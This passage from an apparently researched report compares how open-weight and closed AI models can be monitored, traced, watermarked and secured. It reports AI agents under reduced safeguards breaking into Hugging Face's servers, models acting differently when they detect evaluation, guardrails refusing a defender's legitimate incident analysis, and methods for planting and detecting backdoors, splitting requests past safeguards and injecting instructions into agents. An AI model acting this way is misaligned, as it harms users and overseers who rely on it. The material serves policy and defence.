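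Amodei instead supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Developers would test for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He thinks policymakers should use the tests to determine whether open models are riskier rather than assume the answer. He adds that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective.

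He also gives a reason to doubt that wide access will help defenders as much as attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence could take years to deliver. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, to show how much work a defence takes even in the best case.

Testing before release cannot fully replace monitoring afterwards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, explain that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. After release, the developer of a closed model can fix some problems that the tests missed, but the developer of an open model cannot withdraw the published weights. A rule that requires the same test for both may therefore still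 need to set a larger safety margin for open models. Amodei's post does not propose such a margin.

Both sides of the open-weight debate have money at stake. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the risks to protect itself from cheaper competitors. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but he opposes a ban and denies that such protection was ever his goal. However, his proposals on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese laboratories that compete with Anthropic on price. Many signatories of the July 24 letter profit from open models, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI is said to be lobbying against open weights even though it signed.

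These interests are a reason to be careful with either side's estimate of how dangerous open models are. They matter less to the claim that developers cannot monitor or recall self-hosted copies, which follows from the fact that those copies run on hardware the developers don't control.

### The limits of monitoring closed models

Defenders of open weights can reply that closed services are monitored much less well than this comparison implies, and Anthropic's own report supports them. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building spyware, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. In a Chinese operation to monitor critics of the government, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention.

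The toxin cases show a different limit of monitoring. Anthropic had designed its biological classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, but the researchers were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably judge intent in such technical work, and wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. The company can also count only the misuse it detects, and nobody, including Anthropic, knows what share of all misuse that is.

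Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. A provider that stores requests so it can check them for weapons research also stores medical questions, company secrets and personal conversations. Zero-data-retention agreements protect this information, but they also hid the chikungunya researchers' requests. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires the provider to keep at least some data. Rao and colleagues report the same conflict among the experts they consulted, and note that even the times and details of an AI agent's actions can help an outsider identify its user.

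Such data can also reach a company that users don't know they are dealing with. Anthropic, an American competitor of Moonshot, claims that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as Kimi's, and kept some of them to train its own models. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another had revealed working passwords and internal code from several large Chinese companies.

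Anthropic benefits commercially from making this accusation, and Moonshot had earlier denied a similar one about distillation. But if the accusation is accurate, customers who ran Kimi on their own hardware would have kept their data from both companies. This is a serious argument for self-hosting, although the example also involves a use of AI that many people would want detected.

The public also has to rely on what a company chooses to reveal. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its biological cases, partly because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. This is understandable, but it means outsiders can't check whether the research was as worrying as the company believed. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* relied on Anthropic's account throughout. It also wrongly applied Anthropic's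 caveat about laboratory evaluations to the five cases. Independent access to the evidence would make it easier to correct both Anthropic's claims and such errors.

These criticisms show that closed-model monitoring is incomplete, intrusive and hard to verify, but not that self-hosted use is any easier to monitor. The chikungunya platform recovered from its ban within days, but authorities and other companies still received information about it that they might not otherwise have had.

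### Incidents inside the laboratories

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the database Redis, replied to Amodei on his own blog, antirez. He believes that AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open weights the mildest of its risks. He thinks the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory, while it is testing a new model or when an employee underestimates what the model can do. He cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Monitoring customers would not have prevented this, because no customer was involved.

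Sanfilippo also worries about leaks. Even a very powerful closed model is only a few terabytes of data, and one person with access and bad intentions could release it. The developer could then no longer monitor or recall it, just as if it had published the weights. He argues that companies, by contrast, release open models after testing them and after similarly capable models have been available through an API for some time.

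The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that laboratories need controls on their own tests, but weaker evidence that open release is safe. The developer of an open model also trains and tests it internally, so it faces the same danger before release and then gives up control. Sanfilippo's point about timing has a similar weakness. People who use a model through an API accept monitoring and restrictions, so their earlier access does not make the later publication of comparable weights harmless. His argument also depends on open models continuing to trail closed ones.

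Sanfilippo and Amodei nevertheless agree on part of the remedy. Sanfilippo does not want any company to decide alone whether its model is safe enough, and proposes a joint international safety organisation that governments recognise. Amodei wants mandatory testing before release. Both proposals would apply to closed models, and neither would give developers a way to monitor open models after people download them.

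### Problems that neither kind of model has solved

Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops in 2025 with experts from government, industry and universities, and on a review of 87 papers. It documents what these experts considered difficult, but does not measure how often monitoring fails.

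The report treats searching for misuse as only one part of monitoring. Developers and deployers also need to know whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, was a problem with how the model responded to people, so a search for malicious users would not have found it.

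Rao and colleagues describe several obstacles that affect closed and open models alike:

- Monitors have no agreed standards for what to measure, and it is often unclear what they should do when they find something unusual.
- Developers may know little about how a model behaves inside another company's product, because that company has the information about its users and does not always share it.
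- Existing incident databases use different criteria, there is no central body to receive reports, and some workshop participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.
- A model may behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it does not.
- Companies have few incentives to publish incidents that could expose them to lawsuits or help their competitors.

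The participants also had not settled who should be responsible for monitoring or for fixing the problems it finds. Responsibility is already hard to assign when a second company builds a closed model into its product. It is harder for an open model, because the developer, the person who modified it, the host and the user may all be different parties in different countries.

Of the 32 gaps and barriers that the report lists, only one, the difficulty of tracking effects after release, is specifically about open-weight models. One participant called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The problem is larger than this count suggests, because many of the other gaps and barriers concern how to collect and interpret logs, user feedback and incident reports, which the developer of a self-hosted model receives only if users volunteer them. Better standards would help OpenAI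 or Anthropic interpret the records they already have, but would not give Moonshot any records from a private copy of Kimi K3.

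## Who can still observe how an open model is used and changed?

No organisation can observe every copy of an open model, but several can each see part of what happens to it. The UK AI Security Institute warns that people can run downloaded copies "on private systems beyond monitoring", though many people use open models on somebody else's systems. Casper and colleagues make the narrower claim that open-weight models generally cannot be monitored centrally.

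The operator of a closed service can see the content of requests, identify users and intervene. Each remaining observer of an open model lacks at least one of these abilities.

| Observer | What it can see | What it misses | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution platform | Downloads, uploaded derivatives and their documentation | What people do with a file after downloading it | Remove a model from its site |
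| Inference host | Requests, answers and customer accounts | Use on other hosts and on private servers | Filter requests and close accounts |
| Cloud provider | Who rents which hardware, and when | Normally, which model is running and what people ask it | Shut down a server or an account |
| Outside researchers | Public derivatives, and servers left open to the internet | Private derivatives and protected servers | Publish what they find |
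| Developer | Requests on its own service, and sometimes traces of its model elsewhere | Most use of downloaded copies | Warn others and publish a corrected version |

### What distribution platforms record

A platform such as Hugging Face records how often people download a model and which derivatives they upload. For *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. A repository holds the files for one model and usually a model card, a document describing the model.

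They used these records to reconstruct 1,033,781 links between models and their parent models, drawing on the parent the uploader had declared, statements in the model card, and clues in repository names, such as the endings people add to compressed versions. They then checked a sample of 417 repositories against a separate AI model's assessments. By that measure, about 94 per cent of the links they had found were correct, and they had found about 94 per cent of the links that the AI model identified.

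The map is therefore fairly reliable for what uploaders disclose. It leaves out repositories with restricted access and derivatives that people kept private or uploaded to other sites. It also shows little about how models are used, since one downloaded file can serve a single student or a company with a million customers.

A platform must find a model that breaks its rules before it can remove it. Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find these models reliably. New models arrive constantly and differ in design, and a test that includes fine-tuning each one would be expensive. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute considers removal worthwhile because it slows a model's spread, even though it affects only future downloads. It adds that a developer can offer a safer replacement so that people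 abandon the withdrawn model sooner.

### How use restrictions fade

Platform records could also pass a developer's rules on to everyone who builds on its model. Some licences prohibit uses such as surveillance or malware, and Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) require people who publish a derivative to keep the restrictions. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) therefore treats a derivative as incompatible with its parent if it switches from such a licence to an ordinary one. However, the licence does not transfer automatically when someone changes the weights, so each uploader has to state the terms again.

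Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They started with 1,916 models that carried ethical restrictions and had no recorded parent, and followed 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. Each step was a change such as fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model. They used a program to search the licences for prohibitions connected with particular harms. In a test on 200 licences, 96 per cent of those the program flagged contained such prohibitions, and it found 91 per cent of the licences that contained them.

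The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 35 per cent would display one after two steps and 20 per cent after three. The declines were broadly similar in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

Xu and colleagues also examined whether public records were sufficient to determine if a model's terms were permissive or restrictive. This was possible for 38 per cent of models one step from the source, 26 per cent at six steps and 9 per cent at seven. The decline was uneven, with the share sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps. They chose 20 per cent as the minimum for useful auditing and called the seventh step, where the share fell below it, the "governance horizon".

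The result for the first step probably matters more in practice, because most derivatives are only a few steps from their source. Even at that step, the records were insufficient for 62 per cent of models. Many uploaders had stated no licence, while others had stated one but built on a model whose terms were missing. Merging added a smaller problem, as creators gave permissive licences to 6.6 per cent of merged models with both restricted and unrestricted parents, compared with 4.5 per cent of those whose parents were all restricted.

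For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main public collection of packages for the programming language Python, where packages list the other packages they depend on in machine-readable form. On a scale of licence strictness, the average fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. They conclude that restrictions disappear because of how people derive and document models, not because of openness alone. The comparison supports this only loosely, because it tracks the GPL, a licence that requires derivative software to stay under the same terms, rather than restrictions on harmful use.

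Missing licences are common beyond this group of models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, across Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. At least one item had no declared licence in 62.3 per cent of the chains. Permissive terms were kept through to the application in 95.1 per cent of cases, but no category of licence with obligations was kept in more than 7 per cent.

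Xu and colleagues simulated several remedies. Automatically giving a derivative its parent's terms moved the horizon only when the platform applied the rule to more than half of the models with missing terms, partly because many families have no declared terms to inherit. Requiring a licence for every model worked better, moving the horizon to an average of 8.5 steps at 50 per cent enforcement and 19.8 at 75 per cent, although the second result varied from 8 to more than 30. Part of this improvement is artificial, since the simulation assigns restrictive terms when nobody knows what the original developer intended.

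A restriction that no longer appears on a model card may still be legally binding, and its absence does not show that anyone has misused the model. Many developers never impose one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found custom licences with use policies on 17.8 per cent of the models it examined, and another 3.4 per cent were versions of Google's Gemma, which has a separate policy. The Japanese project LLM-jp uses a standard licence without such restrictions, partly because they can burden responsible users, according to *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

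The loss of licence restrictions is mainly a problem for people who want to follow them, since people who intend harm can ignore a licence. A careful company may be unable to tell which rules apply to a model that is several steps removed from its source.

### Why large models tend to run on hosts

Who can observe requests depends on whose computer runs the model, and memory largely determines that. The weights have to fit into the processors' fast memory. The space they need is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one:

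- A model with 975 billion parameters at one byte each needs about 975 GB.
- A model with 7 billion parameters at half a byte each needs about 3.5 GB.

A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, or others with the same 141 GB of memory each, has 1,128 GB in total. The large model fits on one such server, with about 150 GB left for the conversations it is processing. With the 20 per cent overhead that Solaiman and colleagues estimate, though, it would need 1,170 GB, more than the server has, so the operator might have to limit long conversations or compress the model slightly. The processors alone would cost about $260,000 at early-2025 prices. The small model needs only 4.2 GB with the same overhead and can run on an ordinary laptop.

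Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, for example in four bits (half a byte). Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that compressing below four bits made a model's text significantly worse, so users cannot keep shrinking a large model until it fits on a laptop.

Most people have a strong financial reason to use large open models through a host, which can divide the cost of a large server among thousands of customers and keep it busy all day. Someone who sends a few dozen requests a day would leave the same server idle most of the time. A determined user with money and some technical skill can still rent an eight-processor server by the hour and run the model without a host or the developer's permission.

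### What inference hosts see

On its own traffic, a host can carry out the same monitoring as the developer of a closed model.

A company in OpenRouter's position can learn a lot about how models are used. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use by task, place and time. It found substantial use of open-weight models and a surprising amount of creative role play, alongside help with programming. Download counts would not have revealed this. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and they present the study as a guide to designing and deploying models rather than a search for misuse.

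The main weakness of monitoring by hosts is that each sees only part of the traffic. Several companies may offer the same open model, so a customer banned by one host can continue with another. When Claude refused requests from the operator of the chikungunya platform, the operator had to send them to a different company's model. With an open model, the operator could have changed hosts and kept using the same model. The developer will not see a customer's activity across hosts either, unless the hosts share their records.

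The share of open-model use that runs through hosts is also unknown. The available figures cannot be combined into an estimate because Hugging Face counts downloads, OpenRouter counts tokens, and surveys of the internet count servers. If a company downloaded a model once and processed billions of tokens on a protected server, these figures would include only the download.

### What cloud providers see

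When someone rents a server and installs a model on it, the cloud provider knows who is paying, which processors they use and for how long. It normally does not know which model is running or what people ask it, because the customer's software handles the requests. The hardware reveals little about intent, since a hospital, a university and a criminal group could all rent the same type and number of processors.

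Cloud providers can still disable servers, revoke credentials and block network traffic, according to *Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. But they need a reason to act, and without access to the requests they will often have to get it from someone else, such as a victim or the police.

### What scans of the internet reveal

Some self-hosted models are visible to strangers because their owners leave them open to the internet. Many people run models with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the same computer, but changing one setting makes it accessible from outside. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, searched for exposed Ollama servers over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. Just over 30 per cent were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

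Fewer servers were available at any one time than the total suggests. The researchers saw 36 per cent of the servers only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

The models were mostly small, as the memory calculation suggests. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, appearing on 26 per cent of servers, and those with 1 to 7 billion were nearly as common. Four-bit versions made up 72 per cent of the formats the researchers recorded. Nearly half of the servers could use tools, which let a model run code or operate other software. At least 201 servers had standard instructions telling the model to ignore safety limits. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see these instructions on only some of the servers.

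The scan recorded which models were available but not what people asked them. It also missed servers behind a password or firewall. Someone hiding serious misuse has good reason to protect their server, so the scan is better evidence of careless self-hosting than of malicious self-hosting.

Finding a server does not always reveal who is responsible for it. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16 to 19 per cent of the servers, depending on the method. About 32 per cent were hosted by the largest cloud companies, which can switch them off. Another 32 per cent were on home and telecommunications networks, where there is often no company able to do this. Some owners may not know how their server is being used, because an attacker can send requests to an unprotected server at the owner's expense.

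Which models appear most used also depends on the group surveyed, so one count is not a reliable substitute for another. Llama was the most common family on the exposed servers, ahead of Qwen2 and Gemma2. Dunivin found that Qwen accounted for 49.9 per cent of the open-weight choices in scientific papers that relied on one family of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in only 0.7 per cent of papers despite its millions of monthly downloads.

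### What the developer can still find out

A developer such as Moonshot can get some idea of how people misuse downloaded copies of its model from the misuse it finds on its own service. A method that works on the service will probably work on those copies too, so the company can warn others and improve its next model.

This evidence is indirect and biased. People who have removed a model's safeguards, or who want to avoid monitoring, have little reason to use the developer's service, so a type of misuse that doesn't appear there may still be common elsewhere.

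Fingerprints can help a developer recognise its model in other people's products. Before release, the developer chooses secret phrases and trains the model to answer them with a fixed reply. The developer can later send one of the phrases to a model it suspects is a derivative. If that model gives the fixed reply, it almost certainly descends from the developer's model.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) tested fingerprinting on 11 models. The researchers trained the models to answer ten random-looking phrases with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". For a model with 13 billion parameters, this training took less than a minute on one processor. They report that every model gave the right reply before release and that later fine-tuning erased none of the fingerprints. This was a pilot study by the people who designed the method, so independent tests may be less favourable.

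Such a fingerprint could help show that a commercial product like Anysphere's coding model descends from an open one, even if the company publishes no weights. It cannot identify a copy on a private server that the developer cannot reach. The fingerprint is also technically a harmless backdoor, so if it survives fine-tuning, a harmful backdoor planted in the same way may survive too.

When there is no planted fingerprint, researchers can compare the weights of two models if both are available. The overall difference between the weights doesn't reliably show whether the models are related. One derivative of Llama 2 differed from it by 189 on the study's scale, while three unrelated models differed by only 115 to 145. Casper and colleagues describe more sophisticated methods that reconstruct family trees from the weights or test whether two models were trained independently. These could fill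 gaps in the platforms' records where an uploader hides or forgets a model's origin.

### How well watermarks last

A fingerprint identifies a model, while a watermark identifies text that a model has written. In a common design, a secret key selects part of the vocabulary at each step, and the model slightly favours words from that part. A reader won't notice, but a program with the key can detect that these words occur more often than chance would predict. The operator of a closed model can add the watermark during text generation. With an open model, the person running it controls text generation, so the developer has to build the preference into the weights.

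Gloaguen and colleagues tested five such watermarks on Llama 2 7B. They measured how many marked texts a detector recognised when set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of unmarked texts. The table gives the results for one widely studied design after ordinary changes to the model.

| Change to the model | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Compression to four bits | 98–99% |
| Longer fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% |
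| Short fine-tuning on general web text | 35% |
| Longer fine-tuning on general web text | 22% |

After the longer training on general text, the best of the five watermarks was detectable in only 29 per cent of texts. A user adapting the model for a legitimate purpose could therefore make the watermark undetectable in most texts without meaning to.

A newer method, from *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026), lasts better in some cases. It changes the model's last layer, which multiplies its internal state *h* by a matrix *U* to score every possible next token. The developer publishes *U* + Δ*W* in place of *U*, so each score changes by an amount that depends on the context. The added matrix is a product of three others, Δ*W* = *GSP*. *P* brings contexts with similar meanings together, *S* selects from a set of word lists, and *G* raises the scores of words on the selected list.

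To test a text, the developer calculates how likely each token is under the marked model and under the original, and averages the logarithm of the ratio:

score = average of log(*p*<sub>marked</sub> / *p*<sub>original</sub>)

A token with a probability of 12 per cent under the marked model and 10 per cent under the original contributes log 1.2, or about 0.18. One such token is not enough to show that the watermark is present, but a high average over a few hundred tokens is good evidence of it.

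The detector recognised at least 99 per cent of marked texts when it was set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked ones. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, the detector still recognised all of the model's news-style texts but only 70 per cent of its answers to instructions, which are most of what chatbots produce. Further training on general web text also weakened the watermark, though less than it weakened the older methods.

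OpenStamp requires the developer to keep the original last layer secret, so it cannot protect models whose unmarked weights are already public, such as Kimi K3. Anyone else who wants to check a text has to ask the developer to run the detector. The detector's score also varies with the source of the text, so a false-positive rate measured on news articles may not hold for student essays or computer code. Even if the rate stays at 1 per cent, checking a million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 10,000.

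A watermark can show that a particular model probably wrote a text, but not who used the model. It may help investigators connect the posts in a public disinformation campaign, though it won't help with a weapons plan that never leaves a private computer.

The UK AI Security Institute compares these tracing methods to fingerprints in criminal investigations, which are useful even though a careful person can avoid leaving them. It expects the main barrier to be getting distribution platforms to adopt them. A developer can plant a fingerprint without help, but it would need a site such as Hugging Face to check more than two million repositories for derivatives.

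## Do open models help those who run them and defend against attacks?

Open models can help an organisation that has the staff to secure them. It can adapt the model, keep its data in-house and continue working when a closed service would refuse its requests, but it must also do security work that a closed provider would normally handle. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers depends on the field, and most of the evidence so far comes from cybersecurity.

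### The work that passes to the deployer

On October 16, 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia announced joint guidance for companies that use open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents it as a shared set of risk definitions, tests and controls. The guidance sorts risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types.

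Microsoft and Nvidia think risk depends on the model, what people use it for and the safeguards around it, and they do not regard open weights as dangerous in themselves, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. But an open model often comes as files alone, without the filters and security monitoring that the provider of a closed model often supplies.

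An inference host may filter requests, keep logs and install updates for companies that use an open model, but a company that hosts the model itself has to do this work or pay someone else to. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, adds that open models raise different legal and governance questions from both hosted services and ordinary open-source software.

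Anthropic's Guillaume Princen has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert, an executive director at the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, responds that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, which also allows people to fix them. The fixes help only companies that install them, and Gilbert thinks the business that deploys a model is responsible for securing it, whether the model is open or closed.

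### Checking the file

Someone may have altered a model before the deployer downloads it. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a deployer who tests only that performance may not notice. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise deployers to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming where a file came from before testing what it does.

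Cryptographic signing makes this possible:

1. The developer runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short number. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different number.
2. The developer combines this number with a private key, which it keeps secret, to create a signature.
3. It publishes the signature with the weights, along with a public key that matches the private one.
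4. The deployer calculates the hash of its own copy and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

If the check succeeds, the deployer has exactly the file that the key's owner signed. The deployer still has to get the public key from a source it trusts, because an impostor could sign an altered model with a different key and publish both.

A developer's signature covers one exact file, so it no longer matches once the model is compressed. Whoever compressed the model has to sign the new file, and the deployer has to decide whether to trust that person too. Zentera, a security company, notes that much of what businesses download is a fine-tuned version of another fine-tuned version, with no record of who handled it. Deployers can verify which file they have, but usually not the training that produced it. When a model has no signature, Microsoft and Nvidia recommend recording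 its integrity as an unresolved risk.

Developers have often distributed model weights in Pickle, a format in which attackers can hide code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. Zentera cites the security company JFrog, which in 2024 found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face with hidden code that gave an outsider access to the computer. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing the weights without executable code. Platforms also scan uploads for malicious files, but researchers at F5 Labs warn deployers not to treat such scans as a guarantee.

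### Why tests cannot rule out a backdoor

Signing does not help if the developer planted a backdoor before signing the model, or unknowingly trained it on data that introduced one. Ordinary testing by the deployer is also poorly suited to finding such a backdoor.

If a tester tries 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and gets no harmful answers, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than three in 10,000 prompts of that kind. But whoever plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that ordinary prompts almost never contain, so the model could pass this test and still fail almost every time an attacker supplies the trigger. Running ten times as many ordinary prompts would do little to help find the backdoor.

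Help Net Security describes two recent experiments by security researchers. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in a small Qwen model, which disclosed a software project's credentials when triggered. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. These experiments show that such attacks are feasible, but not how common they are.

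Examining a model's weights may reveal problems that tests of its answers miss. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how very small edits can hide a backdoor in a capable model, and reports that leading AI agents can detect them by searching the weights for anomalies. This is an advantage of open weights, since customers of a closed service cannot run this check. However, a backdoor planted through ordinary training may be spread across many more weights and could be harder to find.

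### Filtering requests and answers

Deployers can also screen a model's inputs and outputs with a guard model, a separate model that checks whether each request or answer breaks a rule. A conventional classifier learns a fixed rule from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule usually means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model, instead takes a written policy as input each time it classifies a request or answer.

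A bank might write a policy that lets its assistant explain how fraud works but forbids it to draft messages that impersonate the bank. The bank's software gives the guard model this policy along with each customer request, then uses the model's decision to pass the request on, block it or refer it to an employee. The software can check the assistant's answers in the same way. If fraudsters find a new trick, the bank can edit the policy the same day. Each check takes time and computing power, though, so a company with heavy traffic may use a small classifier first and reserve the guard model for doubtful cases.

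A guard model's accuracy depends on both the share of harmful requests it catches and the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. When harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of wrong flags can make most warnings false. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 20 are harmful, and its guard model catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would catch 18 harmful requests and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than 98 per cent of its warnings would be false. The bank would have to annoy many honest customers or pay people to review the warnings. It should therefore test the guard model with its own policy and in its customers' languages, and not rely only on a published accuracy figure.

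Attackers can also practise on an open guard model by downloading a copy and rewriting a request until the copy accepts it, without sending anything to the bank. They do not have the bank's policy, but may be able to guess much of it.

The bank's guard model helps against misuse by customers but not by the bank, which can switch it off.

### Logs, permissions and updates

A self-hosting deployer has to keep its own logs if it wants to investigate an incident. It needs a record of the requests and answers, the exact version of the model, the guard model's decisions and any actions the model took with other software. It also has to protect the logs, since they may contain the confidential data that led it to self-host.

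Permissions matter most for agents, AI systems that can use tools such as email, databases and payment software. Attackers can hide instructions in the web pages and documents an agent reads. In 90 days of data from AI systems on its Azure cloud, Microsoft found that malicious links inserted through the outputs of models and tools made up 52 per cent of the attack activity it observed, and attempts to bypass safety measures made up another 16 per cent. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* takes these figures from Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which covers the year to June.

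Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, a responsible person, and only the access it needs, for only as long as it needs it. These limits protect the deployer even if the model has an undiscovered backdoor, because a model cannot disclose credentials it cannot read. Human approval of risky actions can fail because the agent often decides when to ask for it, and an attacker who manipulates the agent may stop it from asking.

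The deployer also has to keep up with new threats. Microsoft and Nvidia advise it to watch for new versions of its model, changes to the sites that distribute it, newly reported flaws and new methods of misuse. Retraining a model may take too long, so they recommend controls that the deployer can change quickly, such as filters, access restrictions and limits on the number of requests. But a company that hosts its own model can test a new version before switching to it.

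### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested the claim that defenders need open models. On July 16, the company disclosed that an AI agent had infiltrated its systems, and said it had tried to analyse the attack with leading American models. Their guardrails blocked the work, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. The evidence contained exploit code and attack commands, so requests to analyse it closely resembled an attacker's requests. OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues* also attributes the refusals to guardrails that did not distinguish attackers from defenders.

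Hugging Face responded to an intrusion by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that the team used the model to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?* adds that self-hosting kept the attack data and credentials inside the company.

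Several days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to two of its own models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards in an internal test. The attack had therefore come from closed models, as Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, and keeping their weights private had not prevented it.

The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no outside company can stop them from using, but weaker evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 was useful because it did not refuse, which would also make it useful to an attacker. In tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

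Closed providers could solve part of the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted model, as OpenAI does through its Daybreak programme. But a company that has not enrolled before an attack may lose time, and it would still have to send its evidence to the provider. If Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model, it would have sent that evidence to the company whose models had attacked it.

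Nvidia cites the case as proof that defenders need open models, but it sells the processors those models run on and plans to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The case is also a single incident, and no one can know how quickly the team would have contained the attack with conventional tools. GLM-5.2 was not the strongest model available, so in this case having a model that would do the task seems to have mattered more than having the most capable one.

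### What the Open Secure AI Alliance has produced

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, three days after the open letter on open weights. SAN counted 37 companies at the start, and Nvidia's list has since grown to more than 120 organisations. Google and OpenAI supported the letter but did not join the alliance. Anthropic did not join either. Shivam points out that joining the alliance is a bigger commitment than supporting the letter, because members are expected to contribute research, code and models.

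Many of the first contributions were members' own projects. Several could help with the deployer's tasks:

- Hugging Face offered its Safetensors format to the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after widely used AI software.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise contributes to SPIFFE/SPIRE, a system for verifying the identity of agents and other programs before they can use company resources.
- IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software.
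- Microsoft's MDASH uses several AI agents to find software flaws, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them.
- Nvidia's NOOA is a research framework that makes the behaviour of agents easier to test and trace.

The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September and has since asked for comments on a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes the exchange as a confidential system for collecting incidents and near misses. It would warn affected organisations and turn recurring failures into shared controls. Rao and colleagues found no central body to receive incident reports, and the exchange could help fill that gap. Companies would still need to report their own failures, and someone who misuses a private copy of a model has no reason to report it.

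On December 1, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and alliance partners. Developers can use it to test a model for weaknesses, train the model further to reduce them, and measure whether the training worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now uses the same risk categories in an index of open and closed models. The index includes both legitimate and harmful requests, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

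IT之家's *助力 AI 管控* reports that Cisco contributed tools that check generated code, personal data, a model's origin and an agent's use of other software. Goodfire is working with Nvidia on monitors that check a model's activations for signs of harmful intent. A company that self-hosts an open model could run such a monitor itself. Model Risk Bench is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents incidents, and like guard models, it helps only deployers that choose to use it.

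### Attackers and defenders in software and biology

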